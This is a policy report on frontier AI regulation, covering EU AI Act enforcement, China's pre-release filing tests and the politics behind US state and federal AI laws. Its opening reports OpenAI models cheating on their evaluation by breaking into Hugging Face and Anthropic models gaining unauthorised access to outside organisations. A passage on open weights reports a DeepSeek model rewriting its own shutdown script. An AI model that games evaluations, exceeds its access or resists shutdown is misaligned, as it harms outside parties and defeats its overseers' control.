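The requests followed security incidents involving models from two of the recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face in July, one of them Sol, were trying to cheat on their own evaluation and had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

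Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a corporate blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the blog post.

Each company voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents about the incidents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a 14 October Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models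 are harder to monitor.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied to the Commission by early December. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

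Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

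The dates could matter a lot for OpenAI, which released Sol to the public on 9 July. If Sol attacked Hugging Face after that, OpenAI was testing a product already on sale, and that testing is much harder to describe as pre-release research. The second model might still fall under the exemption, and so might Anthropic's, depending on which models were involved and when.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since a developer could hardly experiment if every prototype had to meet the rules for a finished product. But most research exemptions are based on the assumption that the research stays in the laboratory. Under the companies' reading, the riskiest tests of the most capable models are outside the Act even when they damage a European company's systems. The Commission's reading would allow it to question how a company in San Francisco runs experiments on a model that it may never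 sell in Europe. A formal case would probably have to settle which reading is right before addressing the quality of any company's safeguards.

### Can 36 people enforce the Act?

Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 staff. If it handled every reply to the August letters, it would have roughly one person for each company. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

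The office's Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, also supports its testing work, and members of the Scientific Panel can carry out evaluations. The office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

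How much the shortage matters depends on the task. A small team can write questions, read answers and pursue one or two large cases, but it can't evaluate every new frontier model when METR alone took three weeks to test GPT-5. The penalty for a misleading answer is heavy, but officials may have to rerun the tests to detect one.

An open letter to EU leaders from Pour Demain, two other organisations and several researchers and politicians makes a similar point. The most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The gap Pour Demain describes is real, though its call for more staff is unsurprising because it campaigns for stronger enforcement.

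The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests what may come next. The duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Lawfare argues that they still made platforms take the law more seriously, but the team enforcing that law was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition cases. Opening formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter would be a similar pace, and any fines before 2028 would be fairly quick.

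### What industry got from the amendments

In 2025, Mistral and other companies asked for a two-year delay to the whole Act. The Commission declined, but that November it proposed narrower changes, called the Digital Omnibus. The EU had adopted the part on AI by the time enforcement began.

The amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, including some used in areas such as hiring and education, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will now apply from August 2028. Many businesses got most of the delay that industry had sought, partly because of lobbying and partly because the technical standards they needed in order to comply weren't ready.

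Developers of general-purpose models got almost no concessions. Their duties stayed in force, and the AI Office received its powers on schedule. A developer that also sells a hiring tool, for example, gained time for the tool but not for the model underneath it. The one modest concession gave systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, a requirement that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

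The amendments also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. OpenAI and Google therefore answer to the same office for their models and for many of the products they make with them. The office's staff will have to divide their time between models and products.

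## How do developers comply in China, where testing comes before release?

Chinese officials routinely test generative AI services before the public can use them, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand to test a model if a company's answers don't satisfy it. According to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, 1,245 services had completed the Chinese process by 31 October 2026. In the United States, CAISI had announced more than 40 evaluations by May.

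These totals cover very different work. The Chinese tests mostly check what a chatbot says about politics, sex, violence or other people, and reveal little about whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### Which services need approval

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The filing duty covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes ordinary chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products for businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

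The measures set no computing threshold, so even a five-person company with a small model may have to file. But they exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, such as a laboratory that uses a model only internally or sells it only abroad.

Generative AI developers in China face a much stricter filing procedure than the legal text suggests. The text uses a procedure from China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch. Regulators then built the stricter procedure for generative AI alongside the old one, and lawyers told Bit Wise that the new procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing.

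### From the form to the filing number

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out six steps:

1. The company contacts its provincial internet regulator and gets a filing form.
2. It gathers the documents, including its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model, writes a safety assessment report and sets up test accounts.
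4. It gives the documents and accounts to the provincial regulator.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the CAC. If not, the company revises the documents or the model and resubmits.
6. The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. The company then receives a filing number or has to file again.

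Many companies hire an agency for steps 2 and 3, but these remain the company's own assessment. Government testing comes in steps 5 and 6.

Officials get one test account with the company's moderation filters and one without, so they can see whether the model itself gives acceptable answers or a filter is catching the bad ones. The second account appears to remove only the filters, which means officials would still be testing a model trained to refuse some requests.

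The CAC keeps its test questions secret, as the White House does with its testing framework. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced some tests to agencies they didn't name, and that a company might have to fine-tune its model several times before officials were satisfied. A company can't really fail, one lawyer said, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The government lists only the models that pass, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

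Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Matt Sheehan, quoted by Bit Wise, wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they felt a model was safe. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. For a company with its own model, Sheehan's description fits the Guangzhou procedure much better than Zhang's. Hers is closer to the lighter route for apps that call a model someone else has already filed, in which the company registers with local regulators and doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report.

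### What counts as a pass

The detailed requirements are in GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is based on a technical document from February 2024, TC260-003. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but it is intended to support filing, so a company would take a considerable risk by ignoring it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it.

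The standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", which covers subversion and separatism but also terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violate other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medicine.

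The company builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

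The third bank includes questions about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. Without it, a company could pass by making its model refuse anything remotely political.

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot, using the smallest samples allowed:

| Check | Needed to pass | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, human check | At least 900 of 1,000 | 912 | 950 |
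| Acceptable answers, automated check | At least 900 of 1,000 | 906 | 947 |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | At least 285 of 300 | 287 | 298 |
| Refusals of ordinary questions | At most 15 of 300 | 12 | 18 |
| Result | All four | Pass | Fail |

Version B does better on the first three checks but fails because it refuses 6% of ordinary questions. The company would have to make it refuse fewer of these questions without giving too many forbidden answers.

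The standard sets pass marks for the overall score but no minimum for each risk, so a model can pass despite a serious weakness. The first bank needs only 50 questions on promoting terrorism, so a sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong, along with 75 others, and still score 90%. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on the subject, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96%. Officials might catch this in their own tests.

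The standard also covers training data. A company can't use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". For each type of data, such as text or images, people then check at least 4,000 items, and 96% must be acceptable. Automated checks cover at least 10% of the data, and 98% of the data checked must pass.

### A student start-up and the big laboratories

To find out what filing costs a small company, a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk posed as a student start-up that had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen model (*Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*). Sellers on the shopping site Taobao quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle a full filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and offered a full refund if the CAC rejected them. The start-up would still have to improve the model itself.

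The wait is probably the bigger problem. Review typically takes two to five months, and a rejection could stretch the process to a year. A start-up with one product may have nothing to sell in the meantime. Some local governments offer subsidies to companies that complete a filing, but many attach further conditions, so a start-up can't count on getting the money back.

ChinaTalk says the student start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba, which is true if it fine-tunes Qwen. If it calls an unmodified, already filed version through an API, it can use the lighter registration route. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions estimates that registration takes two to three months, compared with three to six for a full filing. Many companies are choosing registration. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded 224 new registrations and 133 new full filings.

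Foreign companies can also build on Chinese models. Mercedes-Benz completed a full filing for an in-car assistant that uses a Douyin model, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

Large developers can spread the work over many products. ChinaTalk counted 67 registered products and algorithms from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek, though the count includes algorithm filings, which are easier. Large developers may also avoid a long wait for each new model. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains that the public lists track model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. The CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026.

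Public evidence suggests that testing before release is much more common for a developer's first model than for its later ones. Officials may retest new versions without announcing it, and the standard tells companies to reassess their models after important updates. The rules for AI companions are stricter about repeat assessments. Providers must submit another assessment when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

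Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down services that launch without filing, especially if they have many users or generate illegal content.

The filing rules have also created a market for testing. RealAI offers adversarial testing and monitoring after launch, while BotSmart tests "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to grade other models' answers. Zhipu, a large developer, has hired NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment. This partly supports the argument in Illinois that a mandate will produce the auditors it needs. But many of the Taobao sellers supply paperwork, and a mandate can increase demand for paperwork without making any model safer.

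### Open weights

The filing duty applies to public services, so a developer that only publishes its model's weights appears not to have to file. Anyone who uses the weights to run a chatbot for the Chinese public has to file, but someone who downloads them in another country doesn't.

People who download a model's weights don't get the moderation filters that the developer runs on its own service. In November 2026, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's guardrails. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of runs with the guardrails and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A bank of questions about forbidden content would not have revealed this behaviour.

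About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for its online service and its open weights. DeepSeek will test the weights, without the service's guardrails, for risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that an internal committee must approve the release of weights that match or exceed the strongest open model in any of these areas. The committee is made up of DeepSeek staff and invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. The policy therefore fills part of the gap in the filing rules, but it relies on the company's own testing.

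### Testing a thousand services, and testing for catastrophe

Mandatory testing hasn't stopped Chinese companies from launching AI products. The number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), and passed 700 by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). These totals don't measure how many products companies delayed or abandoned, but they are strong evidence that testing before release doesn't have to halt an industry.

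China manages this volume by using standard questions, having companies do much of the work and sharing the review with provincial offices. These methods would help much less with the tests that METR or CAISI run, because Western governments have only a few dozen frontier models to deal with and the difficulty is finding experts who can spend weeks on each one. The legal rule that a company can't launch without approval would transfer more easily.

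The 31 risks do not name any of the catastrophic dangers in the American state laws, such as help with weapons or loss of control, although officials could ask a model for bomb-making instructions under the headings for terrorism or other illegal content. ChinaTalk found that the CAC rarely emphasises such dangers, and that officials had responded little when leading Chinese companies did poorly on tests for them. Chinese authorities began building a new safety benchmark in July 2026, but the concerns mentioned in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) are data leaks and false answers.

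A 90% pass mark also makes more sense for testing content than for testing catastrophic risks. A chatbot that gives an offensive answer one time in ten would embarrass its developer, but if it gave working instructions for a pathogen that often, a user could get them by asking repeatedly.

The public also learns very little about the models that pass. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, and only nine of those models had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many of the others privately, and some of the models came out before filing began. But a Chinese developer can pass two rounds of government review without publishing any results, while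 a large developer in California must publish at least a summary of its own risk assessments.

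## Why did some developers support state laws that their trade groups opposed?

Chinese developers helped draft the standard on which their country's pre-release tests are based. American developers have also shaped the rules they must follow, but much more publicly, through letters, testimony and campaign money. In 2024, most leading American developers objected to California's SB 1047. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing Illinois's SB 315, including its yearly audit requirement, while several technology trade associations opposed it.

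### What changed between the bills

All four bills would have made large developers write down how they manage catastrophic risk. They differed in what else they demanded.

| Version | Yearly compliance audit | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yes | Yes | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, California, mid-2025 draft | From 2030 | No | Legislators removed the audit |
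| SB 53, final | No | No | Law since September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, first version | Yes | Yes | Governor required a rewrite |
| RAISE Act, final | No | No | Signed March 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | No | Signed July 2026 |

According to a letter from Anthropic (2024), SB 1047 would also have clarified that developers may share legal responsibility for foreseeable harm that others cause with their models. The quality of developers' safety protocols would have partly determined how much responsibility they bore.

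SB 53 lost other requirements besides its audit before it became law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 draft made any theft of model weights a reportable incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. In the example of the stolen weights, the developer would have had to tell the attorney general by 16 March even if the thief had done nothing with the model. The draft also required companies to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, which now go to the state in confidence, and to disclose how long outside testers had with a model and any limits on what those testers could say afterwards. These cuts got less attention than the removal of the audit, but they may matter just as much to outsiders trying to judge a company.

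In New York, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that the audit was "quietly stripped" during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". It doesn't name the companies involved. (Dougherty reported that New York had kept a single audit for companies when they first become large enough to qualify, but the amended text has none.)

### Letters, testimony and endorsements

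OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024. In its letter to Scott Wiener, the bill's author, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and American competitiveness. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply was mostly accurate. OpenAI did object to a state dealing with harms from nuclear and biological weapons, but that objection was about who should make the rules and didn't identify a problem with the rules themselves.

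Anthropic discussed SB 1047 in much more detail in its letter to Governor Newsom. It had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they had adopted many of its suggestions, including dropping a proposed new regulator. It now leaned in favour but said it was "not certain". It welcomed the liability provisions but was more worried about the audits, because auditors would have had to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care" to avoid harm, and a state agency could have set binding requirements for how audits were done.

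Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill.

The industry split differently over SB 53. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes Anthropic as an early proponent and OpenAI and Meta as soft supporters who warned about inconsistent state laws. Trade associations changed their positions less than the developers did. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the July draft, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws could violate the Constitution by burdening trade between states.

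OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified to an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026, before senators introduced the frontier AI text of SB 315 in the second week of May. Her testimony therefore supported states acting together and can't be read as an endorsement of the bill's audit. OpenAI endorsed the bill on 13 May in a statement to Capitol News Illinois. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) quotes the statement, which didn't mention the audit, although the bill contained it by then.

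NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, opposed SB 315, as did the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the bill's audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights names only Anthropic and OpenAI as exceptions to the technology lobby's opposition. It does not include Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI among the exceptions.

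| Bill | Who | Position | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws" |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Leaned in favour | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| SB 1047 | Meta | Concerned | The bill could make California unfavourable to AI development |
| SB 1047 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | "Premature", and would "duplicate the federal efforts" |
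| SB 53 | Anthropic | Supported | Would have preferred a consistent federal approach |
| SB 53 | OpenAI, Meta | Soft support | A patchwork of state rules could slow innovation |
| SB 53 | Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | State AI laws may be unconstitutional |
| RAISE Act, final | OpenAI | Favourable, after it was signed | Part of "a de facto nationwide approach" |
| Before SB 315 | OpenAI, April testimony | Open to state action | Three states could "lead in advancing aligned frameworks" |
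| SB 315 | OpenAI, May statement | Supported | "Clear rules" are "increasingly important" |
| SB 315 | Anthropic | Supported | Its lobbyist told a Senate committee so |
| SB 315 | TechNet | Objected to the audit | Auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" |
| SB 315 | NetChoice | Opposed | The audit is "an impossible compliance burden" |

### Why the associations held out

NetChoice's testimony ends with a note that its views are not necessarily those of its members. A trade association represents many companies, but SB 315 covers only a handful. Most of the others would gain nothing from the law and might reasonably fear that legislators would later extend audits to them.

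NetChoice argued mainly that audit standards and certified auditors were lacking. It asked legislators to remove the audit requirement, or at least to commission a study first and delay the requirement until the gaps it found had been filled. This was a fair request, and Virginia had already chosen to start with a study.

Other parts of the testimony were weaker. NetChoice warned that compliance costs would fall hardest on start-ups, but only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor. It also objected to a ban on deploying models with "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to vague terms about children's emotional distress, neither of which is in the enacted law. Moore had reported two weeks earlier that the child-safety rules were in a separate House bill, so NetChoice may have been criticizing the wrong text.

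The associations persuaded very few legislators. According to Dougherty, SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The two best-known developers' support for the bill probably weakened the associations' case, since it is hard to argue that a duty is impossible when companies that must perform it say they support it.

### Money for and against the sponsors

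Technology industry donors also put money into the 2026 elections, mostly through two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million to push for light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

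The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the money isn't spent on elections. This condition is less restrictive than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

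By late June, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, more than the $22 million spent by groups favouring lighter regulation, according to figures from Transformer that Fortune (2026) cited. The total for the whole election cycle reached $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of election filings gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Micah Lasher beat Bores in the June Democratic primary by 39% to 35% with most votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

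The result is weak evidence of whether voters dislike AI safety laws, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher's behalf, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. Leading the Future may have wanted to warn other legislators as much as to keep Bores out of the seat. Bores said that the attacks would deter other state legislators from regulating AI, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Illinois legislators don't seem to have been deterred, since they passed SB 315 in May, during the campaign against Bores.

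Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November, defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Public First Action, an advocacy group that Anthropic substantially funds, put $3 million behind Wiener in October, according to Zhou's *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (2026). It had also given $500,000 to a pro-Wiener super PAC that was active in the primary, according to Legis1.

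But Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, counted at least $18 million in spending from all sources for Wiener and $5 million for Chan. Wiener also had more experience and started earlier, so it's hard to attribute his win to the AI money.

Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. This was the network's largest spending on a competitive general election race, and she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general election money went to candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

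The donations also show that OpenAI doesn't have one political position. The company endorsed SB 315 while its president was paying for a campaign to override laws like it. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI's employees gave to the same side as Anthropic.

### A wish for one standard

OpenAI says it backed SB 315 because it wants one set of rules, and its record mostly fits that explanation. In 2024, SB 1047 would have been the first law of its kind, and other states might have passed different ones. By May 2026, California and New York had nearly identical laws. SB 315 "closely mirrors" them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a company that complies in all three already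 follows something close to a national standard.

The audit requirement in the Illinois bill made state laws less alike, so a desire for uniform rules can't by itself explain why some developers supported the bill. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, complained about this difference when Governor Pritzker signed the bill, saying that everything apart from the audit was "defensible" and very close to SB 53 (Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*).

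OpenAI may have privately tried to remove the audit. The bill came out of closed negotiations that involved both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said the talks had identified "recommendations and red lines". The bill kept the audit and both companies endorsed it, so the audit probably wasn't a red line for either.

### Low added cost

One reason may be that SB 315's audit is much milder than the one Anthropic worried about in 2024. Auditors won't have to decide whether a company took reasonable care, and no state agency will set binding requirements for them.

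The other duties added little for a company that already complied with SB 53. The fines are also small. The maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's. Even in 2024, Anthropic thought SB 1047 would be a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours".

But low cost explains not fighting a bill better than it explains endorsing one. Anthropic's 2024 letter listed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that already had safety frameworks. Google should therefore have found SB 315 nearly as cheap to comply with, yet NYU Stern doesn't list it among the companies that endorsed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic must have seen some further benefit in public support, even if it was only goodwill from legislators.

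### Advantage over rivals

Critics of SB 315 told Reed that the leading companies want the law and that it creates barriers for start-ups. But the audit is not much of a barrier to start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue, because they don't have to undergo it. A start-up might still worry about taking on all of the law's duties at once when it reaches that threshold, though most would welcome that much revenue.

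An advantage over other large companies is more plausible. Anthropic complained in 2024 that some developers had no safety policy and that others had been vague about theirs. A law that makes every large developer publish a framework and pay for an audit costs Anthropic relatively little and forces less careful rivals to catch up. The law would have this effect whether or not Anthropic intended it. A company that wants everyone to be safer would ask for the same law as one that wants to burden its competitors, so a company's support for SB 315 doesn't show which motive it has.

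### Concern about risk

The best evidence of sincere concern is a company asking for rules that could hurt it. In a 2024 letter, Anthropic argued that transparency alone would let companies publish "very weak" safety practices, and that the law should add "harder incentives", such as liability for catastrophes. A company that only wanted low compliance costs would have had little reason to make these arguments.

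In its letter, however, Anthropic complained that the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short and the protections for whistleblowers too broad, and it opposed state intervention before any harm had occurred. These positions may be reasonable, but they are also convenient for a developer.

The two companies also disagreed in Illinois before they agreed on SB 315. In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from some lawsuits over catastrophes. The shield covered harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage (PPC Land, 2026). PPC Land described OpenAI's support as a shift from resisting strict bills to promoting a permissive one. OpenAI said the bill focused on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting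 liability for catastrophic AI harm*). It's difficult to see how a liability shield would reduce that risk unless developers could qualify only by taking precautions they would otherwise have skipped.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Anthropic backed an opposing bill. Anthropic also supported House Bill 4705, which went further than SB 315 by adding duties to protect children who use chatbots. That support is weaker evidence of concern than it first appears, because the duties would probably have cost OpenAI more than Anthropic, since many more young people use ChatGPT than Claude.

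Anthropic's record therefore fits concern about catastrophic risk better than OpenAI's does, although Anthropic's positions also served its interests for much of the time. OpenAI's actions are mostly explained by its desire for uniform rules and the low cost of SB 315. OpenAI could also have become more worried between 2024 and 2026, as models became much better at hacking, but that would make its support for a liability shield in April 2026 hard to explain.

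### What would tell the motives apart

Companies' responses to stricter proposals would reveal more about their motives than their responses to SB 315 did. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty that the next step should be more outside evaluation of models' risks and of whether they are ready for release. If only one state required this, a company worried mainly about risk should support the rule despite its cost, while a company that wanted uniform rules should oppose it or at least ask the state to wait for others.

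Lowering the revenue threshold for audits would test the wish for an advantage over start-ups. A developer that wanted to burden smaller competitors would welcome the change, while one that had supported SB 315 because it was cheap would have no strong reason to care. (A developer worried about risk might support it too if smaller companies were building dangerous models, so its reasons would matter.)

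The first audits, in 2028, will also provide evidence of why OpenAI and Anthropic supported these laws. If the audits are expensive and intrusive and both companies still support audits in other states, low cost can't have been the main reason. It probably was the main reason if their support fades after they start paying for audits.

If Congress passed a weaker law that overrode SB 315, companies that mostly wanted a single standard would accept the weaker rules, but companies that mostly feared a catastrophe would not.

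## What do companies want from federal law, and what have they offered instead?

Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, so no company has yet had to choose between a weak national rule and stronger state ones. OpenAI and Anthropic say they want a federal law with some outside checking. In the meantime, they and four other companies have promised President Trump that they will hire auditors, under an accord with no penalties.

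### Federal law against state law

A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them. Congress can legislate without preempting state law. The federal minimum wage, for example, is a floor, and states can set a higher one. If a federal AI law worked the same way, Illinois could keep its yearly audit requirement even if federal law required no audit. But if Congress preempted state rules on audits, Illinois's requirement would no longer apply, whether or not the federal law replaced it.

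President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to try to discourage state AI laws, which a president can't preempt by executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. He also told White House officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

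California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later, and New York and Illinois completed their laws during 2026. The White House had responded to AI risk mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws, but its attitude began to change after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock thought its safety rules were the best anyone had proposed at the federal level, but that its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced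 AI.

### What the first FRONTIER Act would have done

Obernolte and Trahan cut the draft from nearly 300 pages to a 74-page bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws but defines developer size differently. A developer is "large" if, over the preceding three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

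The federal bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, which it describes in almost the same words as Illinois's SB 315. It would also give the auditor access to the company's staff and systems, so the auditor could interview the safety chief rather than rely on an organisation chart.

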